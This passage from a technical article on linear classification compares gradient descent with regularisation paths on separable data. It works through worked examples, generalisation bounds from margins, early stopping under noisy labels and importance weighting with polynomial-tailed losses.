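The right side tends to 0 as L grows, so v is 0. In the example, L cannot exceed 101, which allows a v of up to 0.045.

If a linear model with a strictly convex loss has any minimisers, they form a flat set. Two minimisers must give every example the same score, because otherwise their average would have a lower risk. They therefore differ only by a vector at right angles to every example. Each gradient is a combination of the examples, so gradient descent from zero never moves in those directions and converges to the shortest minimiser. The regularised solutions have the same limit.

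Strict convexity matters here. The modified Huber loss is not strictly convex, because it is 0 for all scores of 1 or more. For the flipped examples (0.1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), the shortest weight vector with zero risk is (10, 0). Gradient descent with small steps first raises both weights to fit the second example, then raises only the first weight, and ends near (10, 0.7).

### A bound for every time

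For convex losses without a minimiser, the starting point is the distance inequality that Ji and colleagues used for one step:

‖w_{k+1} − w‖² ≤ ‖w_k − w‖² + 2η(R(w) − R(w_{k+1}))

Wu and colleagues sum it over the first t steps, starting from w_0 = 0. The distances in between cancel. Every R(w_{k+1}) is at least R(w_t), because the risk never rises when η is at most 1/β, so

‖w_t − w‖² ≤ ‖w‖² + 2ηt(R(w) − R(w_t))

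Dividing by 2ηt and rearranging gives their Lemma 3.3, which holds for every vector w:

R(w_t) + ‖w_t − w‖²/(2ηt) ≤ R(w) + ‖w‖²/(2ηt)

The right side is the penalised objective with λ = 1/(ηt). Gradient descent has no penalty term, but its risk is still strictly less than the penalised objective at any w.

Now let w be u_λ for this λ, written u for short. Since ∇R(u) = −λu, convexity gives

R(u) − R(w_t) ≤ ⟨∇R(u), u − w_t⟩ = −λ⟨u, u − w_t⟩

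Putting this into the lemma and dividing by λ gives

½‖w_t − u‖² ≤ ⟨u, w_t⟩ − ½‖u‖²

The right side equals ½‖w_t‖² − ½‖w_t − u‖², so

‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

The penalised solution u_λ therefore lies in a ball around w_t whose radius is 71% of the length of w_t. A line from the origin that is tangent to this ball makes an angle of 45° with w_t, so the angle between u_λ and w_t is at most 45°. The ratio ‖w_t‖/‖u_λ‖ lies between 1/(1 + 0.707) and 1/(1 − 0.707), which Wu and colleagues state as 0.585 and 3.415.

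This holds at every step for every smooth convex risk, whether or not it has a minimiser. It cannot give a bound on the absolute distance without further assumptions, because the paths may end at different points. The function of Suggala and colleagues comes fairly close to the limit. As the start approaches the edge, the angle between the two end points, measured from the start, tends to 35°.

For the two points in the plane, the agreement is much better. With the exponential loss and gradient flow, the angle between w(t) and u_λ is 2.3° at time 1 and 0.6° at time 1,000, when w(t) is 1.35 times as long as u_λ.

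Paik and colleagues use the same lemma, extended to varying step sizes, to compare objective values. With λ = 1/(ηt), the quantity R(w_t) + (λ/4)‖w_t‖² is at least the minimum of R(z) + (λ/4)‖z‖², by definition, and at most the minimum of R(z) + λ‖z‖². In the one-number example at time 100, the quantity is 0.063, and the lower and upper bounds are 0.058 and 0.139. These bounds constrain the risk and the length of w_t together, but not its direction.

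### When the distance tends to zero

With λ = 1/t, the penalised solution for the two points in the plane is

u_λ = (2W(t/8), W(t/2))

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of xe^x. Gradient flow is at (2 ln(1 + t/8), ln(1 + t/2)). For large x, W(x) is about ln x − ln ln x, so the penalised solution lags behind by about (2, 1) ln ln t. The lag is along the limit direction, and a different pairing removes it. Wu and colleagues pair each w_t with the penalised solution that has the same component along û.

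| Time t | Distance with λ = 1/t | Distance with equal components along û |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| 10^6 | 5.1 | 0.09 |
| 10^12 | 7.0 | 0.05 |

They proved that with this pairing the distance tends to 0 for the logistic loss if the support vectors span the same space as all the examples. This condition holds whenever every example is a support vector, which is true of the two points in the plane and is common in high dimensions.

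The proof looks at the components at right angles to û. On both paths they converge to the same finite vector, the minimiser of

G(v) = Σ e^(−⟨x_i, v⟩), summed over the examples with the lowest score under û

The condition ensures that G has a finite minimiser, because moving v far in any relevant direction makes some support vector's score very negative. For gradient descent, the components of the lowest-scoring examples' gradients perpendicular to û must eventually cancel, which happens at the minimum of G. On the regularisation path, the penalty also pulls v towards 0, but this pull shrinks relative to the lowest-scoring examples' gradients in proportion to 1/‖u_λ‖, so squaring the time only halves the distance in the table's last column.

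### Two examples whose paths separate

Wu and colleagues' counterexample uses two examples, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), both labelled +1, with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0). As with the earlier pair (1, 0) and (1, 1), the second example ties for the lowest score but has a coefficient of 0, so the support vectors span only the horizontal axis and the condition fails.

With the exponential loss, the risk is ½e^(−γw₁)(1 + e^(−γ₂w₂)). The ratio of the two entries of the negative gradient is

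h = (γ₂/γ)/(1 + e^(γ₂w₂))

Gradient flow moves along the negative gradient, and a regularised solution points along it. The two paths therefore satisfy

- gradient flow: dw₂/dw₁ = h
- regularisation path: w₂/w₁ = h

For gradient flow, integrating gives e^(γ₂w₂) ≈ (γ₂²/γ)w₁ when w₁ is large, so w₂ grows like (1/γ₂) ln w₁. On the regularisation path, w₂e^(γ₂w₂) ≈ (γ₂/γ)w₁. The extra factor w₂ is of order ln w₁, so w₂ grows like (1/γ₂)(ln w₁ − ln ln w₁). The penalty's effect on w₂ never becomes negligible, because w₂ keeps growing.

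The table uses γ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.5.

| w₁ | w₂, gradient flow | w₂, regularisation path | Gap | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.68 | 2.13 | 0.55 | 3.0° |
| 100 | 7.33 | 5.36 | 1.97 | 1.1° |
| 10^4 | 16.67 | 12.93 | 3.73 | 0.02° |
| 10^6 | 25.88 | 21.16 | 4.72 | 0.0003° |

The gap grows without bound, like (1/γ₂) ln ln w₁, while the angle goes to 0. No other pairing avoids this, because to raise w₂ by 1 we would have to move along the regularisation path until w₁ was about e^(γ₂) times as large, which adds far more distance than it removes.

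The divergence matters little in practice, because gradient flow takes a time of about 6 × 10^26 to reach w₁ = 100, and the gap there is still below 2.

### Neither zero nor infinity

Wu and colleagues conjectured that for logistic regression on separable data the distance always tends to either zero or infinity, and that a geometric property of the data, perhaps their condition on the support vectors, determines which. No proof or refutation seems to have been published by early December 2026, but three examples are enough to refute the conjecture as stated.

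Let the flipped examples be (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0, 0), under which the scores are 1, 1 and 2. The first two examples are the support vectors, and they span only the first two coordinates. By symmetry the second weight is 0 on both paths. With the exponential loss, the third entry of the negative gradient is

h = ½/(1 + e^(w₁ + w₃))

times the first. As before, gradient flow satisfies dw₃/dw₁ = h and the regularisation path satisfies w₃/w₁ = h.

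Since h shrinks like e^(−w₁), its integral is finite, and w₃ converges to (ln 2.5)/3, about 0.31, under gradient flow from zero. On the regularisation path, w₃ = w₁h, which tends to 0. The distance between the two paths therefore tends to about 0.31 under the best pairing of their points. The same happens with the logistic loss, where the limit is about 0.33.

The same reasoning applies whenever every lowest-scoring example has a positive coefficient α_i, which is true of almost every data set. The other examples add only a finite amount to the weights in total, and under gradient descent the part of that amount outside the span of the support vectors stays in the weights. In the regularised solutions, the penalty shrinks this part towards 0. The distance therefore tends to the length of the part that gradient descent keeps, which also depends on where gradient descent started. The distance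 can grow without bound only for exceptional data sets, such as the one Wu and colleagues constructed.

### Early training

The 45° bound compares gradient descent with a penalised solution, which may be far from û at that time. Bao studied how long gradient flow on the exponential loss, started from a nonzero point, takes to point roughly towards û.

The direction w/‖w‖ turns at a speed of at most ‖∇R(w)‖/‖w‖. The gradient norm is at most R(w), which is of order 1/t, and ‖w‖ is of order ln t, so the total turning up to time t is at most of order ln ln t. Most of the turning has to happen early. For the two points in the plane, gradient flow from zero starts 36.9° from û and is 21.3° away at time 10 and 6.2° at time 1,000.

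Bao proved that the cosine of the angle to û grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln ln t until it reaches a threshold that depends on the data. A matching upper bound shows that it grows no faster than that order. The threshold is at least γ̂, and close to √γ̂ if the average example has a score near 1 under û. For γ̂ = 0.1, cosines of γ̂ and √γ̂ correspond to angles of 84° and 72°. The result extends to the logistic loss and, with small enough steps, to gradient descent.

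The guarantee is weak in two ways. First, when training starts at zero, a lower bound on the cosine needs no theorem about dynamics. The weights are always a combination of the examples with positive coefficients, and each example has length at most 1 and scores at least γ̂ under û, so the cosine is at least γ̂ at every time. Second, the constants are enormous. With γ̂ = 0.5, an average score of 0.8 under û and a start of length 1, Bao's proof gives an upper bound of about 10^15,000 on the time needed to raise the cosine from 0.2 to 0.4. The weights align far sooner in Bao's simulations, and the paper leaves improving the threshold as an open question.

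### Large initial weights

If training continues from a model trained on an earlier task, the initial weight vector may be long and point the wrong way. In *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization*, Xiao and Jia (2026) studied gradient descent on the logistic loss starting from R·u_0, where u_0 is a fixed vector and R is a length, not the risk. They proved that as R grows, the path of gradient descent divided by R converges to a fixed path made of finitely many straight segments. The error is of order 1/√R, or (ln R)/R if the step size is below a smoothness limit.

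The limiting path has two stages:

1. While some scores are negative, the velocity is the weighted sum of the examples with negative scores, because the slope of the logistic loss is close to −1 for all of them.
2. Once no score is negative, the velocity is the shortest vector among the weighted averages of the lowest-scoring examples.

In their illustration, the flipped examples are (2, 0) and (1, 2), with equal weights, and u_0 = (−1, −0.2). Both scores are negative at first, so the path moves with velocity (1.5, 1) until the second score reaches 0 at (−0.4, 0.2). It then moves horizontally to (0, 0.2), where the first stage ends. In the second stage it continues horizontally to (0.4, 0.2), where the two scores are equal, and then follows the maximum-margin direction, (2, 1).

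Suppose the examples also have a third coordinate, equal to 0, and the third initial weight is R. No update changes that weight, but it is 0 in every penalised solution. The two paths are therefore at least R apart at every time, even though they share a limit direction. The 45° bound still holds if we replace ‖u‖² in the penalty with ‖u − w_0‖² and measure the angle from w_0, because Lemma 3.3 in that form holds for any starting point.

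The path between the start and end of training can also matter. Xiao and Jia give an input that the model classifies correctly at both points, but whose loss peaks at about R/25 in between. The peak falls in the second stage, where the gradients are exponentially small, so for R = 1,000 gradient descent would need about 10^347 steps to reach it.

A loss peak in the first stage comes much sooner. On the same path, the input (1, −2, 0.7) with label +1 has a score of 0.1R at the start, −0.1R at the first bend and 0.3R when the first stage ends. For R = 1,000 and a step size of 1, the loss on this input rises from almost 0 to about 100 after 400 steps, and falls back to almost 0 after 800.

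## What the limit says about test error

Gradient descent and the regularised solutions have the same limit direction, so in the limit they have the same test error, which is the probability of mislabelling a new example from the distribution that produced the training data. The equivalence theorem assumes nothing about that distribution, so it gives no bound on the error. A bound needs a further argument, and the classical one uses the margin.

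### What a margin guarantees

We can bound the test error of the maximum-margin direction û by leaving out one example at a time. We take n + 1 examples of length at most 1, flipped so that every label is +1, and call their margin γ̂. As before, ŵ = Σ α_i x_i is the shortest vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and the α_i add up to 1/γ̂². We then remove one example x_p, find the shortest vector w′ that gives each of the other n examples a score of at least 1, and test w′ on x_p. It follows from the dual objective Σ α_i − ½‖Σ α_i x_i‖² that w′ can misclassify x_p only if α_p is at least 1.

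- Suppose w′ gives x_p a score of 0 or less. Adding x_p to the combination for w′ with a coefficient of 1 raises the dual objective by 1 − ⟨w′, x_p⟩ − ½‖x_p‖², which is at least ½. The maximum with x_p therefore exceeds the maximum without it by at least ½.
- Deleting x_p from the combination for ŵ lowers the objective by ½α_p²‖x_p‖², because a support vector has a score of exactly 1. The two maxima therefore differ by at most ½α_p².

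Both can hold only if α_p ≥ 1. Since the α_i add up to 1/γ̂², at most 1/γ̂² of the n + 1 examples can fail the test. Each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected test error after training on n examples is at most the average of 1/(γ̂²(n + 1)) over random samples. With 10,000 training examples and a margin that is always at least 0.1, this bound is at most 1%, however many weights the classifier has.

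General margin bounds cover any weight vector, including one from the middle of training, and let some examples miss the margin. Shamir used a version from 2003 by David McAllester. With high probability over the sample, every w whose direction gives all but a share p of the n training examples a score of at least g has a test error of at most order

p + √(p/(g²n)) + 1/(g²n)

up to logarithmic factors. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) gives the first bound with an asymptotically tight trade-off between the margin, the share of examples that reach it, the sample size and the probability of failure.

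These bounds need independent training examples from the same distribution as the test examples, and they are informative only when g²n is large. Training data can be separable without g²n being large. If n examples of length 1 are at right angles to one another, ŵ is their sum, γ̂ is 1/√n, and the bound on the test error is 1. The leave-one-out test gives the same result, because the solution for the other examples gives the left-out example a score of exactly 0.

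### When the whole distribution has a margin

Shamir assumed that some unit vector gives every example the distribution can produce a score of at least γ. For gradient flow from zero on the exponential loss, with n training examples, the test error at time t is then at most of order

1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n)

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability and for all t at once. The same bound holds for gradient descent on the logistic loss with a step size of 1. For stochastic gradient descent it holds in expectation, for the average of the iterates.

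Proving this from the limit direction would give a very weak result. The direction approaches û at a rate of 1/ln t, which guarantees that every example has a positive score only once 1/ln t is below about γ. For γ = 0.01, that takes e^100 steps, or about 10^43. Shamir instead considers only how long gradient descent takes to reach some large margin on most of the examples.

It follows the same steps as the bound for polynomial tails in the section on the tail of the loss, now applied to the exponential loss. If the current risk is ε, then for any p between ε and 1, at least a share 1 − p of the examples has a score above

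(γ/2) · ln(p/ε)/ln(1/ε)

under the normalised weights. Gradient flow brings ε below 1/(γ²t). For γ = 0.1 and t = 10^6, ε is at most 10^(−4), so at least 99% of the training examples score above 0.025. McAllester's bound turns this into a bound on the test error, and choosing p to suit t and n gives the result.

Shamir also showed that the number of mistakes on the training set can't fall much faster. The proof uses a data set with most examples at (1, 0) and a few at (−½, 3γ). Gradient descent first fits the majority and misclassifies the minority, and it changes direction only when the majority's gradients have become small. After t steps with a step size of at most 1, it still misclassifies about n/(26γ²t) examples. Classifying all n correctly can therefore take on the order of n/γ² steps.

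Shamir claims in his paper's title that gradient methods "never overfit" on separable data. The theorem supports this in the sense that its bound on test error never rises with t, although the error itself could still move up and down below the bound.

### More classes and heavier tails

With k classes, the loss is a function of the k − 1 differences between the right class's score and the other scores. In *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*, Schliserman and Koren (2025) proved finite-time bounds on the test loss that depend on the norm in which this function is smooth. For the multiclass logistic loss, which is smooth in the max-norm, the bound is again 1/(γ²t) + 1/(γ²n), and k enters only through logarithms. For some other losses with exponential tails, which add up a separate penalty for each wrong class, they constructed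 data on which the test loss is at least of order k/(γ²t) + k/(γ²n). With 1,000 classes, the same guarantee takes about 1,000 times as many examples. The asymptotic theory doesn't show this difference because it gives all these losses the same limit direction.

For a tail like z^(−b) and a fixed number of classes, the bound on the test loss is of order

(γ²t)^(−b/(b+2)) + (γ²t)^(2/(b+2))/(γ²n)

Here the second term grows with t, because the weight vector gets longer and this increases the loss on misclassified new examples. The bound is lowest when t is about n. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2023), gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the test loss for two classes and essentially any smooth loss.

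The test error need not get worse in the same way. Under a polynomial tail, Shamir's bound implies that late in training at least a share 1 − p of the examples scores above (γ/2)p^(1/b). Substituting this into the margin bound with p = (γ²n)^(−b/(b+2)) gives a test error of at most order p throughout late training. If γ²n is 10,000 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound is about 5% for the loss 1/z, 0.2% for 1/z⁴ and 0.01% for an exponential tail. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a heavier tail gives a larger test error on any particular distribution.

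### Noisy labels and more weights than examples

Wu and colleagues studied Gaussian inputs with covariance matrix Σ and labels that follow a logistic model with a true weight vector w*. The true score ⟨w*, x⟩ has a bounded spread, so even w* mislabels a constant share of new examples. But Σ has rank at least n, so the training data are almost surely separable, and gradient descent goes towards û, which fits every noisy label.

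Stopping early avoids this. Suppose training stops when the training risk first falls to that of w*. By the summed distance inequality from the previous section, the iterate just before that is no farther from w* than the starting point was, so its length is at most 2‖w*‖. For short weight vectors, the gap between training and test loss shrinks like 1/√n. The stopped iterate therefore has nearly as low a test loss as w*.

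With infinitely many inputs, w* can be infinitely long, in which case the proof uses only its most important components. Wu and colleagues concluded that for every problem of this kind, early-stopped gradient descent approaches the lowest possible logistic loss as n grows. They proved a faster rate when w* has finite length. The estimated probabilities also approach the true ones (calibration). The test error approaches its minimum too, because the excess error is at most √2 times the square root of the excess logistic loss. Regularised solutions with a suitable λ have similar guarantees.

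As the weights grow, however, the estimated probabilities go to 0 or 1. The true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, so the mean squared difference between the two stays above a positive constant. The logistic loss on new data goes to infinity, as we saw in the first section.

Wu and colleagues ran gradient descent with 2,000 weights and 1,000 examples. The variance of the i-th input was i^(−2), and w* had 1 in its first 100 entries and 0 in the rest. In this model, even w* mislabels about 29% of new examples. The test loss and the test error both came close to their minimum at a suitable stopping time, then rose as gradient descent began to fit all the labels.

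#### What fitting every label costs

Classification error doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector, so the argument about infinite loss doesn't apply to it. Wu and colleagues gave a separate lower bound in their Theorem 4.2. If Σ has rank of order n ln n and the true score depends on only a few inputs, then with high probability every weight vector that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n).

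We can see where such a bound comes from by rescaling each input to variance 1 and supposing that only the first affects the labels. A constant share of the training labels then disagrees with the sign of the first input. A weight vector (1, v) fits these labels only if v contributes enough to reverse the sign of their scores, so the squared contributions from v sum to at least order n. With about n ln n other inputs, that sum is at most about n ln n · ‖v‖². The length of v is therefore at least of order 1/√(ln n), and so is the angle between the weight vector and the true direction.

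The excess error, however, is only of the order of the angle squared, which is 1/ln n. The classifier disagrees with the best one on a share of inputs proportional to the angle, but those inputs lie close to the true boundary, where both labels are almost equally likely, so choosing the wrong one adds little error. Some classifiers that fit all the data have excess error of this order, because the shortest v that overturns only the wrong scores has a length of order 1/√(ln n). The rate in Theorem 4.2 is therefore too high, since it is the square root of the rate these classifiers reach.

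The conclusion about sample size still holds after the correction. When the excess error falls as 1/ln n, halving it requires squaring the number of examples, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) proves a lower bound of order 1/ln n for a different noisy model, without assuming that only a few inputs matter. In that model, the data form two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, each label is flipped with a fixed probability below ½, and the number of inputs is about n ln n.

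In the same model, they showed that early-stopped gradient descent reaches the best rate any method can achieve when the variances of the inputs decay fast enough. If the variances decay like i^(−2), that rate is n^(−2/3). In an experiment with 972 examples, 3,888 inputs and 10% of the labels flipped, the excess error fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

In both papers the stopping time depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice. The theorems show that a good stopping time exists, but a practitioner would have to look for it with held-out data.

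#### Why both results stand

Shamir's distribution has a margin γ that stays the same as the training set grows, so γ²n grows with n and the margin bound becomes stronger. In the noisy model, the training data are separable only because there are at least as many inputs as examples, and there may be no line that classifies all new examples correctly. With many inputs of similar variance, the examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so γ̂²n stays near 1 and the bound gives almost no guarantee about test error.

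Wu and colleagues point to earlier work on *benign overfitting*, in which the limiting maximum-margin classifier predicts well despite fitting noisy labels, under suitable conditions on the distribution. They describe the advantage of early stopping as an additional effect that doesn't contradict this work.

The result also does not necessarily carry over to large neural networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) hypothesises that large, deep image classifiers with competitive test performance do not benefit from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. The paper contrasts this with theoretical analyses of shallow networks, in which fitting noisy labels eventually hurts. In one of its experiments, the training set has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars with random labels.

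### Example weights and the choice of loss

Ji and colleagues found it odd that losses with exponential tails are so popular, because the classical theory of classification suggests that many convex losses should work well. Since margins do not fully explain this popularity, they also asked how exponential and polynomial tails compare in training time and sample size.

The user may want something other than a larger margin. Suppose the training set has ten times as many cats as dogs, but the classifier will be used on equal numbers of each. A standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed weight a_i, larger for dogs.

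With the exponential loss, a_i e^(−z) equals e^(−(z − ln a_i)), so the weight only shifts the score by a constant. As the scores grow, the shift becomes negligible, and the limit direction is û whatever the weights. With a polynomial tail, a_i z^(−b) equals (a_i^(−1/b) z)^(−b), so the weight rescales the score. The rescaling still matters however large the scores get, and the limit direction minimises Σ a_i s_i^(−b).

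For the two points in the plane, multiplying the second point's loss by 16 moves the limit direction for the loss 1/z from (0.78, 0.62) to (0.45, 0.89), which strongly favours the second point. With the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero still tends to û, but the effect of the weight fades slowly.

| Time t | Angle to û, equal weights | Angle to û, weight of 16 on the second point |
|---|---|---|
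| 10^3 | 6.2° | 16.3° |
| 10^6 | 2.6° | 7.5° |
| 10^12 | 1.2° | 3.6° |

Importance weights can therefore still help with an exponential tail if training stops early.

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) used the 2020 equivalence theorem to derive the weighted limit for polynomial tails. They then compared test errors on data from two clusters, one per class. The training set had τ times as many examples from the majority class as from the minority class, and the test set had equal numbers of both. With enough inputs and a sufficiently large τ, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. Under the same conditions, the test error can go to 0 with the loss 1/z and a minority weight of about τ³.

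The cube is surprising because the usual weight is τ, which makes the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The cube comes from the fixed-point condition for the limit direction, which for the loss 1/z gives example i a coefficient proportional to a_i/s_i². When the examples are nearly at right angles and similar in length, the score s_i is proportional to that coefficient, so both are proportional to a_i^(1/3). A weight of τ³ therefore multiplies each minority example's coefficient by τ, which compensates for the minority having τ times fewer examples.

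Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks without regularisation, continuing past the point where the networks fitted all the training data. They compared cross-entropy, the logistic loss for neural networks, to a loss with a 1/z tail. One task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten cats for every dog in the training set. The other was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where one of the four combinations of hair colour and gender had only 33 of the 3,255 training images. Both test sets were balanced.

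- Importance weights improved test accuracy with the 1/z tail on both tasks, and raising the weights to a power above 1 improved it further. With cross-entropy, the weights had little effect.
- The weighted 1/z loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy.
- Early stopping improved both losses when they were weighted. The 1/z tail then kept a statistically significant lead on the cats and dogs, while on the hair-colour task the two losses were closer.
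- Against other methods for unbalanced data, the results were mixed. A loss that rescales and shifts the scores for each class was 2 points better on the cats and dogs after extensive tuning, and about equal on hair colour.

Ten runs per setting make the difference between the two weighted losses fairly convincing. However, the theory does not cover the networks, and the experiments use unbalanced data, where importance weighting is most useful. They give no reason to prefer a polynomial tail when the training and test data have the same distribution.
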